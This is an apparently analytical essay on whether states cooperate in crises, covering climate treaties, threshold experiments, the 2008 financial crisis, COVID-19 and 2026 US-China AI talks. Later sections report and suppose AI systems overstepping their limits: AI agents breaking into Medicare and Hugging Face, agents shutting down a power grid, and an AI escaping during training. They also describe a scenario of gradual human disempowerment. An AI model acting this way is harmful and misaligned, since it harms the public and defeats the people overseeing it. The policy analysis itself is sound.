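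People could give up aerosol sprays with little trouble, but fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Much of the carbon dioxide from burning them stays in the air for centuries, so voters who pay for cuts now get only part of the benefit, and the rest goes to people not yet born. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, while almost every household and business causes some carbon emissions. A ban on trade with countries that burn coal would cover nearly every country. The EU has tried a milder approach since January 2026, charging importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and a few other goods.

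Governments also disagree about who should pay. The United States has emitted more carbon dioxide since the industrial revolution than any other country, but China now emits the most greenhouse gases, roughly 30 per cent of the annual total. American politicians point to the current figures, while Indian politicians point to the historical record. Both arguments have some merit, and a fund the size of the one for ozone could not settle the dispute.

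According to Sunstein, influential American studies at the time found that Kyoto would cost the United States much more than it gained, even if every member complied. He does not endorse their figures, only argues that officials believed them. His theory explains why the United States supported the Montreal Protocol and opposed Kyoto. It also fits the Europeans, who resisted cuts in CFCs but later pushed for cuts in carbon. Daniel Magraw, replying in a 2008 version of Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, objected that the comparison played down the differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis was unreliable. The second objection is stronger against using such calculations to set policy than against Sunstein's claim that governments were guided by them.

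If Sunstein is right, cheaper clean energy should change what governments will accept, and some of that has happened. China subsidised its solar panel and battery factories partly because it wanted to lead those industries, and the subsidies drove down prices. So competition between states helped lower the cost of cutting emissions, though it also led to American and European tariffs on the same goods. Rivals could also cooperate directly. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their national targets together, which made the Paris Agreement much easier to reach a year later.

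### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

Climate scientists warn of tipping points, levels of warming beyond which an ice sheet, for example, might collapse irreversibly. The article *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains why a tipping point could, in theory, make cooperation easier. If the United States were confident that enough other countries would cut their emissions for its own cuts to prevent a catastrophe, cutting would be in its interest. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett argues that the threat of catastrophe then enforces the agreement. This requires every country to know where the threshold is.

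Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this on 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten for real money. Each could spend up to €11 on poker chips that stood for cuts in emissions, with ten chips at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than a threshold number of chips, every member lost €15, which came out of a separate €20 if necessary.

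With a threshold of 150 chips, a fair share was 15 chips, costing €6. Each player ended up with €32.50 if all ten bought that many, and €16 if nobody bought any. Before buying, the players told one another what the group's target should be and how much they would contribute, but neither was binding.

One hundred students knew that the threshold was exactly 150. The others knew only the range from which a computer would draw it at random. Barrett and Dannenberg worked out beforehand how wide the range could be before cooperation failed. Once the group has reached the bottom of the range, another €1 chip costs a player 95 cents, because the player gets 5 cents back. If the range is 10 chips wide, the chip lowers the risk of losing €15 by ten percentage points. That is worth €1.50, so a selfish player should buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only 75 cents to the buyer,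 though it is worth €7.50 to the group. The break-even width is about 15.8 chips.

The results were close to this prediction:

| Threshold | What happened to the ten groups | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 reached it | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 were certain to reach it; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | All failed | 55% |
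| 135 to 165 | All failed | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 1 had a 7% chance; the other 9 had none | 18% |

Players in the last three versions still bought some chips, mostly cheap ones, but too few to help much. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) had reported an earlier experiment in which people cooperated when they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be, but not when they didn't know what threshold would trigger it.

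Countries negotiate repeatedly and learn as they go, whereas these students played only once. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Australia play a similar game over ten rounds in groups of six. Groups that knew the threshold avoided disaster 90 per cent of the time. When groups knew only that the threshold lay within a very wide range, their average chance of avoiding disaster was 42 per cent. Halfway through, some groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range. A vague warning did not help, and a precise one raised the chance to 61 per cent, although with ten groups in each version the improvement could have been luck.

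In a later online experiment with 750 people, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell varied both how much groups had to give and what they knew about the threshold for avoiding disaster. When avoiding disaster took half of the group's money, every group that knew the threshold reached it, and 80 per cent of the groups given a range of possible thresholds still contributed as much. When it took three-quarters of the money, only 64 per cent of groups reached a threshold they knew exactly. Groups can therefore fail even when they know the threshold if the cost is high, though moderate uncertainty need not prevent success when the cost is lower.

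Barrett and Dannenberg changed only the range between versions of their game, so they can fairly say that uncertainty caused the collapse. It is less clear that governments behave like the players. The students were equally rich and equally at risk, they spent money on their own behalf, and the loss came within the hour. A government spends its voters' money on benefits that go largely to foreigners and future generations, while industries lobby against the spending. Hurlstone and colleagues also admit that they cannot tell whether the sums in their game match what real countries would have to pay.

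Other experiments add some of the missing features. In one that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, the software made three poor players pay the maximum in the early rounds while three rich players paid nothing. The groups kept to that pattern unless players could announce pledges. With pledges, the rich players offered to make up the difference and the groups did much better. This is encouraging for climate talks, but governments have made such offers for decades and often failed to pay.

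Governments also have tools that the students lacked. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that when countries are too unsure where a threshold lies to cooperate out of fear of crossing it, they need ways to punish those that do not do their share, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade limits. This applies to climate change, where estimates of the carbon dioxide concentration that would destabilise the polar ice sheets have ranged from 350 to 550 parts per million, and the air already contains more than 420.

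### A slow crisis in AI

An AI crisis could also be slow. If companies used AI for a little more office work each year and hired slightly fewer people, unemployment would rise by a fraction of a point at a time, and governments would not have to act in any particular month. In August 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady. A Danish study that year, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found almost no effect on pay or hours. Both studies predate the models of 2026, and neither shows a general loss of jobs.

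A government can deal with much of the harm from AI job losses by itself, by taxing companies' profits and supporting people who lose their jobs. Other countries matter because companies and investment can move to them. More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent to limit that problem, but in June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions after the United States threatened to retaliate. A tax on AI profits would fall on many of the same companies. The ozone treaty also had an advantage that would be hard to repeat, because DuPont could support a ban on CFCs while expecting to sell the replacement. An AI company that automates office work would lose sales if governments restricted that automation.

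*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version of the problem. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power or any single breakthrough occurring. Governments now need their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives even unpleasant rulers some reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and the companies that ran it paid most of the taxes, rulers would have less reason to do so. Elections might continue, but citizens would have lost the power to put pressure on governments by striking or refusing to serve.

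Rivalry would make this harder to resist. A government that kept human officials and soldiers to preserve its citizens' influence might fall behind one that replaced them, so each government would have a reason to replace more of them. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination as well as domestic regulation. If they are right, the state could remain the main unit for governing AI while becoming less legitimate, because its citizens would have fewer ways to influence it.

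*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of slow decline assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. Mass unemployment might instead bring a financial crash, riots or a government elected to stop it, any of which could cut off the investment that AI needs. The slow crisis would then produce a sudden one, with unpredictable results.

Another objection is that governments can be independent of their citizens' taxes without turning against them. Norway has earned huge sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. Many other oil states are not, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that institutions built early can survive a change in how the government is funded. People might also use AI to monitor officials, organise and argue their case. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that oil never replaced Norway's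 civil servants, soldiers or voters, and that AI could replace the first two. Nobody has tested their thesis, and doing so would be hard because the early stages of the process it describes would look much like ordinary economic growth.

If there is a point beyond which people could not recover their influence, nobody knows where it is. The threshold experiments suggest that such a vague warning is unlikely to make rival governments cooperate, particularly when slowing down is expensive. Better measurements would at least show the direction of change. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, about half of tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions, which are mainly taxes on work. If that share fell steadily while the use of AI grew, governments would be depending less and less on their workers. Most finance ministries already collect these figures, and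 any of them could start tracking the share without waiting for an agreement.

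## The 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19: two sudden crises with opposite results

Governments can put off dealing with a slow crisis for years, but they had a few weeks at most when the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008 and when a new coronavirus spread out of China in early 2020. After Lehman's collapse, they lent to one another and agreed common rules for banks. During the pandemic, they closed their borders, kept masks and vaccines for themselves and quarrelled over who was to blame. Anyone who expects an AI disaster to bring governments together has to explain why the response would be like that of 2008 rather than 2020.

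### Dollars for some

Lehman had borrowed heavily, much of it overnight, to invest in American property and mortgages. When house prices fell, its lenders stopped renewing the loans, and on 15 September 2008 it filed for bankruptcy with more than $600 billion in debt. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, had helped save another investment bank that spring but said it had no legal way to save Lehman. Banks could not tell which of their competitors would fail next, and largely stopped lending to one another.

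The panic reached Europe because European banks had bought American mortgage investments with borrowed dollars. A French bank might borrow dollars for a week to buy a bond that paid out over thirty years, so it had to borrow again every week. The European Central Bank could create euros but not dollars. If European banks had run out of dollars, they would have had to sell their American investments for whatever they could get, which would have lowered the value of the same kinds of investments at American banks. It was therefore in the Fed's own interest to lend abroad.

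The Federal Reserve supplied dollars to foreign central banks through swap lines, which its *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines* explains. Suppose a euro is worth $1.25 and the European Central Bank needs $10 billion. It sells the Fed €8 billion for the dollars and promises to buy the euros back within three months for $10 billion plus interest. It then lends the dollars to banks in the euro area. Because the buyback price is fixed, the Fed loses nothing if the euro falls, and if a borrowing bank fails, the European Central Bank takes the loss.

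The Fed had opened fairly small swap lines to the euro area and Switzerland in December 2007. The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke asked his colleagues to let a three-person committee that included him open more as needed. He preferred no limit, so that he would have "my own bazooka", according to the transcript in Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released*. By the end of October, 14 central banks had lines. Lending through them peaked at $583 billion in December 2008, according to *Federal Reserve Financial Crisis Response*.

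The euro area, Switzerland, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Denmark, Norway and Sweden could draw dollars from the Fed without asking again. Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea needed further approval and could take no more than $5 billion at a time. According to *Bankers' Trust*, a history of cooperation among central bankers, the Fed turned down at least seven others: Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey.

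Countries where American banks had a lot of money at stake were more likely to get a swap line, but these banks had more at stake in India than in several countries that got one. *Bankers' Trust* attributes the difference partly to friendship. Guillermo Ortiz, who ran Mexico's central bank, was well known and liked at the Fed. Some Fed officials still wanted to send Mexico to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which usually attaches conditions to its loans to governments in trouble. Brookings (2018) describes the decision to help Mexico as "crossing the Rubicon". Much of the evidence for friendship comes from central bankers describing their own relationships after the rescue had worked, so it may overstate them. Even so, the Fed had set its own criteria, and India could not appeal to anyone else.

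Neither China nor Russia appears on either list. China had nearly $2 trillion in foreign reserves and did not need to borrow dollars, but it could have done a lot of damage. Henry Paulson, then the US Treasury secretary, wrote in his memoir *On the Brink* that in 2008 Russian officials had suggested that China join Russia in selling large amounts of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bonds. The aim, he wrote, was to force Washington to prop up the two giant American mortgage companies. By his account China declined, and it had good reason to, because a fire sale would have reduced the value of its own holdings. Russia denied the story.

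### The summit and the rules for banks

The G20, made up of 19 countries and the European Union, had been a forum for finance ministers since 1999. Its leaders met for the first time on 15 November 2008, in Washington. The G20's *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) gave an agreed account of the causes of the crisis, including the failures of regulators "in some advanced countries", a diplomatic reference to the United States. The leaders promised not to raise new barriers to trade or investment, or restrict exports, for 12 months. They later extended the promise, according to the OECD's *Washington DC, United States 2008*. The World Bank found in March 2009 that 17 of the 20 had already restricted trade, though the measures were mostly small.

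The leaders also agreed to bring emerging economies into the Financial Stability Forum, a group of regulators and central bankers from mostly rich countries, according to Insurance Journal's *Main Points from G20 Leaders Summit Communique* (2008). In London in April 2009 they turned the Forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed to triple the IMF's lending capacity to $750 billion. The Board looks for dangers in the financial system and has its members review one another's rules, but it cannot give orders. Every year it publishes a list of about 30 banks whose failure would hurt the world economy, and these banks have to meet stricter requirements.

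The most important new rules, Basel III, came from a committee of bank supervisors in Basel, Switzerland, that predates the crisis. They require banks to hold more capital, which is roughly the money that a bank's shareholders lose before its depositors do. Under the old rules, a bank with €100 billion of loans and investments, adjusted for risk, needed only €2 billion of the safest kind of capital. Under the version that the G20 leaders endorsed in 2010, it needs €4.5 billion, plus €2.5 billion if it wants to pay dividends freely. A loss of €3 billion would have wiped out the old minimum, but a bank with the full €7 billion would still have €4 billion.

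Basel III is not a treaty, so each government has to write it into its own law, and competition has slowed this down. In 2025 the EU postponed part of the final instalment to 2027, partly because the United States had not adopted its version.

Most countries had no say in the response to the 2008 crisis. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Assessing the G-20 Declaration* criticized the Washington summit at the time for excluding every African country except South Africa. Chatham House says that many of the states the crisis hurt had little influence on the remedies. Rich allies were not guaranteed help either. When Iceland's three big banks collapsed within days in October 2008, Britain, a fellow NATO member, used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the assets of one of them, where many British people had savings. Iceland had to borrow from the IMF.

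### Closed borders and missing masks

On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a public health emergency of international concern, the highest alarm it could raise at the time. It knew of 7,818 cases, 82 of them outside China. WHO made the declaration under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, but its accompanying advice against restricting travel or trade was not binding. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. By the end of March, 93 per cent of the world's people lived in countries that restricted entry by foreigners, according to the Pew Research Center.

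Some of these closures worked as intended. New Zealand and Australia kept the virus largely out for long periods and had far fewer deaths in 2020 than most of Europe, which suggests that a government may be right to ignore an international body's advice.

Export bans are harder to defend, because each one keeps goods at home by making the shortage worse elsewhere. By late April 2020, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories with bans or limits on exports, mostly of medical goods such as masks and ventilators. Germany stopped most exports of masks on 4 March, just as Italy, then the worst-hit country in Europe, was asking other EU members for help. Within about two weeks, the European Commission persuaded Germany and France to ease their restrictions and introduced a common system of permits for exports outside the EU. The EU thus restored cooperation among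 its members by moving the barrier to its outer border.

### Vaccines and blame

In 2020, WHO and two international vaccine organisations set up COVAX so that countries could buy vaccines together and share them by population. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Rich countries joined but also signed their own contracts with manufacturers. By late 2020, countries with about a seventh of the world's people had reserved more than half of the doses, and Canada had secured enough to vaccinate its population several times over. COVAX relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and when infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government held back exports until the autumn.

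COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022 and had delivered almost 2 billion by the time it closed at the end of 2023, close to the total it had promised but two years late. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Rivalry did get some vaccines to poorer countries. Xi Jinping said in January 2022 that China had sent more than 2 billion doses abroad. Joe Biden promised 500 million American doses in June 2021 and stressed that they came without conditions.

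Rivalry did much more harm to the joint response. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, where doctors had found the first cases. Trump called it the "Chinese virus". The G7's foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement that month because the Americans insisted on the term "Wuhan virus". Australia called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic in April, and within weeks China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley. The Security Council took until July to pass a resolution calling for ceasefires during the pandemic, because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention WHO.

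A WHO team that visited Wuhan in early 2021 considered a laboratory leak extremely unlikely, but the organisation's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had struggled to get raw data. In June 2025 another group of WHO advisers thought the evidence favoured transmission from animals to people. They could not rule out a leak, because China had still not provided information they had asked for.

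Trump stopped American payments to WHO in April 2020, accusing it of favouring China, and began to withdraw the United States from the organisation. Biden cancelled the withdrawal. Trump restarted it on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026, so WHO lost its largest donor.

### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but only by postponing the hardest part, an annex on sharing viruses and the products that companies develop from them. Under the annex, countries where a new virus appears would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return WHO would get a share of the vaccines, tests and drugs to distribute. Rich countries have agreed on a share of 20 per cent of the vaccines produced in a pandemic emergency, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026),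 an NPR report.

The dispute is about when a company has to sign a contract. Many poorer countries want anyone who uses the data to sign first, because afterwards these countries will have nothing to bargain with. Richer countries reply that this would slow research when speed matters most. Chinese scientists put the coronavirus genome in a public database in January 2020, and companies started on vaccines almost at once. James Love, who runs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, proposes leaving the data open and requiring a contract only when a company wants to sell its product in a country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, another campaign group, objects that by then the company can refuse to sign. Love's plan would probably work for the EU, because companies want to sell there, but much less well for Malawi.

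Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026 and gave themselves another year. In September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. They said they made significant progress at the November round, and three more rounds are due by March 2027 (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). Countries must adopt the annex before they can sign the agreement, which then needs 60 ratifications (Free Malaysia Today, *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty*, 2026).

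Meanwhile the United States is making its own deals with individual countries, offering health aid in exchange for pathogen data. Suerie Moon, a global health scholar in Geneva, told NPR that these deals were like termites in a house that the others were still building.

### Testing the four conditions

Chatham House compared the two crises and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, and concluded that the response to 2008 succeeded because four conditions held at once. The crisis harmed all the major powers alike, so none could gain by standing back. Institutions that could respond were already in place, officials agreed on the cause, and a few people had the authority to act without waiting for everyone else's consent. The table applies these conditions to the three crises and to the Great Depression, which the paper does not examine.

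| | Harm shared evenly | Institutions in place | Agreement on the cause | Concentrated authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s | Broadly | Few and weak | No | No | Tariffs and failed rescues |
| 2008 | Broadly | Yes | On the remedy more than the cause | Yes, at the Fed | Loans within weeks, bank rules within about two years |
| WannaCry, 2017 | No | National ones only | On the fix at once, on the culprit after seven months | Inside some countries | National reforms |
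| COVID-19 | No | Yes, with little money or power | On the virus, not on its origin | Inside each country | A treaty not yet in force |

The condition on causes should be split into what caused the crisis and who was to blame for it. According to *Bankers' Trust*, the central bankers of 2008 disagreed about why the crisis had happened. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, thought banks were suffering from their own excesses and at first opposed helping them, while Jean-Claude Trichet of the European Central Bank saw a temporary panic. They could still agree that banks needed dollars. In 2020 scientists knew within weeks which virus they were dealing with, while economists at the same stage of the financial crisis had been less sure of its cause, but governments disputed who was to blame. Blame for 2008 fell mainly on American banks and regulators, but nobody had to prove it with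 evidence that only Washington held, and the United States was paying for much of the rescue.

In 2020, presidents and prime ministers had sweeping emergency powers at home, which let them ban exports overnight, but nobody had similar powers over the shared supply. Concentrated authority also has drawbacks even when it works. When a member of Congress asked Bernanke which foreign banks had received the Fed's dollars in the 2008 crisis, he answered "I don't know", because foreign central banks had chosen the recipients. The economists Bordo, Humpage and Schwartz write that the swap lines that supplied these dollars raised fears that the Fed was bypassing Congress's control over spending.

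The best evidence for the condition on institutions comes from March 2020, when the pandemic also caused a rush for dollars. The Fed again offered dollars to the same 14 central banks, and its lending reached $449 billion by late May, according to Exante Data's *Fed swap lines during the 2020 global pandemic*. That spring, with Trump in the White House and relations with China getting worse, cooperation in finance worked and cooperation in health mostly did not. The Fed had a tested procedure and could create the dollars other countries needed at almost no cost to Americans, whereas sending masks abroad left fewer for American nurses.

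But the swap lines never required rivals to cooperate, since the Fed chose its partners. They also depend on American goodwill. Money and Banking's *Central Bank Liquidity Swaps*, a primer by economists, notes that American allies now doubt many of Washington's commitments, although Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, said in June 2025 that the Fed was still prepared to use the lines.

WannaCry was malicious software that locked people's files and demanded payment to release them. Starting on 12 May 2017, it infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. It disrupted more than a third of the hospital trusts in England, costing the health service £92 million. Many organisations had not installed a fix that Microsoft had published two months earlier. A British researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by registering a web address he had found in the code.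 Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but Chatham House finds that little changed internationally because no institution was responsible for the international response. North Korea and the United States were also both open to blame. The United States and Britain accused North Korea of the attack that December, and the attackers had used a hacking tool stolen from America's National Security Agency. Six weeks after WannaCry, the NotPetya attack used the same tool and did more damage.

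In the 1930s, shared economic harm made governments less willing to cooperate. The New York stock market crashed in October 1929, and in June 1930, despite protests from more than a thousand economists, Congress passed the Smoot-Hawley Act, which raised tariffs on thousands of goods. Canada and several European countries retaliated, and in 1932 Britain abandoned its long-standing policy of free trade. When Austria's largest bank failed in 1931, other countries' central banks lent Austria too little, and France held up a second loan because it wanted Austria to drop a planned customs union with Germany.

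The crash alone does not explain the tariffs. The House of Representatives had passed its version of the bill five months before the crash, to keep a promise to farmers. The economists Barry Eichengreen and Douglas Irwin found in 2010 that countries that kept their currencies tied to gold raised trade barriers more than countries that let their currencies fall, since tariffs were one of the few ways left to protect jobs. In 2008 most large economies had other tools, and their officials knew what had happened in the 1930s. Bernanke had studied the Depression as an academic, and *Bankers' Trust* reports him saying that he learned from it not to let the money supply collapse and to make sure that people could still get credit. Officials facing a first AI disaster would have no earlier one to learn from.

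### What the comparison can bear

Chatham House says it chose its three crises because they differed in their impact and in how governments responded. It drew its four conditions from the same cases it used to illustrate them, and only one of the three produced lasting international rules. Almost anything true of 2008 and false of 2020 would fit the results equally well, such as an American president who wanted an agreement. Other crises count against the condition on shared harm. Chernobyl contaminated some countries far more than others, and one government was clearly at fault, yet a treaty followed in five months. The attacks of 11 September 2001 hit one country, yet the Security Council acted within weeks. Shared harm seems to matter less than whether any powerful state has a reason to obstruct the response.

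Scholars disagree about how well the response to the 2008 crisis worked. In *The System Worked* (2014), the American political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that international bodies responded quickly and well, and that trade and output recovered much sooner than after 1929 although the first shock was worse. His critics answer that the IMF had too little money and that the G20 did little to raise more when the crisis was at its worst. In *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014), the Canadian political scientist Eric Helleiner argued that the system came out largely unchanged and as dependent on the Fed as before. The debt crisis that followed also counts against Drezner's view, since Greece lost about a quarter of its output.

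Drezner is right that the outcome was far better than in the 1930s, but his critics explain it better. The Fed's lending dealt with the immediate emergency, and the summit and the new rules came later, so 2008 is weaker evidence that international institutions work than it first appears. As with American support for the ozone treaty, one powerful state found that acting for the common good was also in its own interest.

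### An outage or an attack

In the Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that an AI crisis could begin with major AI companies' systems failing at the same time, disrupting the banks, hospitals and food supplies that had come to depend on them. This looks like the most hopeful kind of crisis, because everyone would suffer at once and nobody would have meant it. Wilkinson and colleagues propose extending the Financial Stability Board's existing arrangements for crisis coordination to financial shocks that AI causes.

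However, an outage would be unlikely to hit all the major powers equally. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. China largely escaped because few organisations there used the software. A failure at OpenAI or Anthropic would similarly hurt America and its allies first. China would suffer as well if the failure came from something both countries use, such as a widely copied open-weight model, or if AI trading programs set off a crash in linked markets. Even then, engineers might fix the problem within days, and politicians would lose interest. No major international rules followed the CrowdStrike failure.

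A crisis over an attack could go much worse. Suppose AI agents working through rented servers in several countries shut down part of the power grid in eastern China one night. They might belong to the American military, to criminals using a stolen model, or to a company that had lost track of a training run. The company might not know its agents were responsible, just as OpenAI did not at first know what its agents had done to Hugging Face and Medicare, and Beijing would want to respond before the company found out. Washington would have reasons to keep any computer logs private while its lawyers and generals studied them, much as China withheld early data on the virus. Each government would use the powers it already had, such as blocking foreign models or cutting foreigners off from its own, as Washington did in June 2026.

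Governments could take years to agree on who was to blame, so it would help to settle in advance how they would investigate. In aviation, the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization have the country where an airliner crashes lead the inquiry, and let the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft each send a representative. The inquiry's purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. This works much less well when a government shot the plane down, as Iran did in January 2020. But it would suit an investigation of an AI that escaped during training, and an accused government that refused to take part would look guilty.

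After a large cyberattack, other countries might need the best defensive AI models as badly as European banks needed dollars in 2008, and American companies would probably have them. Washington would give up less by sharing access with an ally than by giving away masks or vaccines, and it would have a selfish reason to share, since an attack on a foreign bank or hospital can spread to American ones. Washington would also decide who got access. The countries the Fed helped first in 2008 were mostly those whose officials it had known for years, so a government that wants access should start asking before it needs help.

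## The United States and China: the 2026 dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. If an American AI system did serious damage in China, for example, Beijing would need to know quickly whether the United States had intended it. But the agreement includes almost no detail about how the channel would work, and by late November there was no public sign that it was open.

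### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, during the Biden administration. They issued no joint statement. Afterwards the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their industry.

The one joint commitment of 2024 came on 16 November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Neither side gave up much, since the United States, Britain and France had promised the same in 2022 and no government can inspect another's command system to check. Still, Xi made this commitment to his main rival two months after China had declined to endorse a longer set of principles on military AI, drawn up in Seoul and supported by about 60 countries,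 that included a similar line on nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed with Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Before the visit, Fudan University's centre for AI governance in Shanghai noted American press reports of plans for an official dialogue led by Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Beijing confirmed the plan a few days after the visit. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) says that both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. The two governments agreed to talk before OpenAI's agents broke into Medicare and Hugging Face, so those incidents cannot explain the agreement. They probably do explain why the talks turned to warnings.

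On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Greer said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks, although reopening them had been Beijing's most consistent demand. Li called the talks "not bad". The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" but did not address the American proposal.

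Four days later Trump received Xi at the White House. Trump had written on social media that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The two governments published separate texts after Xi's visit ended on 25 September. According to extracts in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese text, in Global Times' *China, US reach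 consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes the same channel and a "China-US AI dialogue", with the next round in November.

The two governments openly disagreed only about what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint, and kept writing "AI". In November, Bessent also announced an agreement on a more serious subject that Beijing would not confirm.

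Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained which incidents would count or what each would have to tell the other. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the summit left unresolved.

### Shenzhen and the agreement nobody wrote down

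Bessent described the next step in a speech in New York on 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

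The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Beijing's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account quotes nothing from Trump on AI and does not mention the incident channel, a round of the dialogue, or military AI.

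The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on much more. According to AsiaOne, he said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". But VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with Bessent's version, but it could equally describe a rule about chatbots.

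Bessent's two phrases also differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone's choice of target or a missile-defence system's reaction within seconds, while "major military actions" might cover only the decision to launch an attack. The narrower reading is more likely, because the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. The administration's dispute with Anthropic in February was also partly about such weapons.

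Even the narrow version of a commitment to human involvement has a gap, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within three seconds would satisfy it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine. He expects fatal mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The 2024 promise, which both governments put in writing, covered far less.

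On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what they would contain or give a date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report. In Shenzhen he had spoken against "any form of globalist regulation", which Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts with Xi's position. Trump's two statements are consistent if he objects to rules from world bodies but not to rules he makes with Xi. The American vote against the UN's scientific panel suggests that this is his view.

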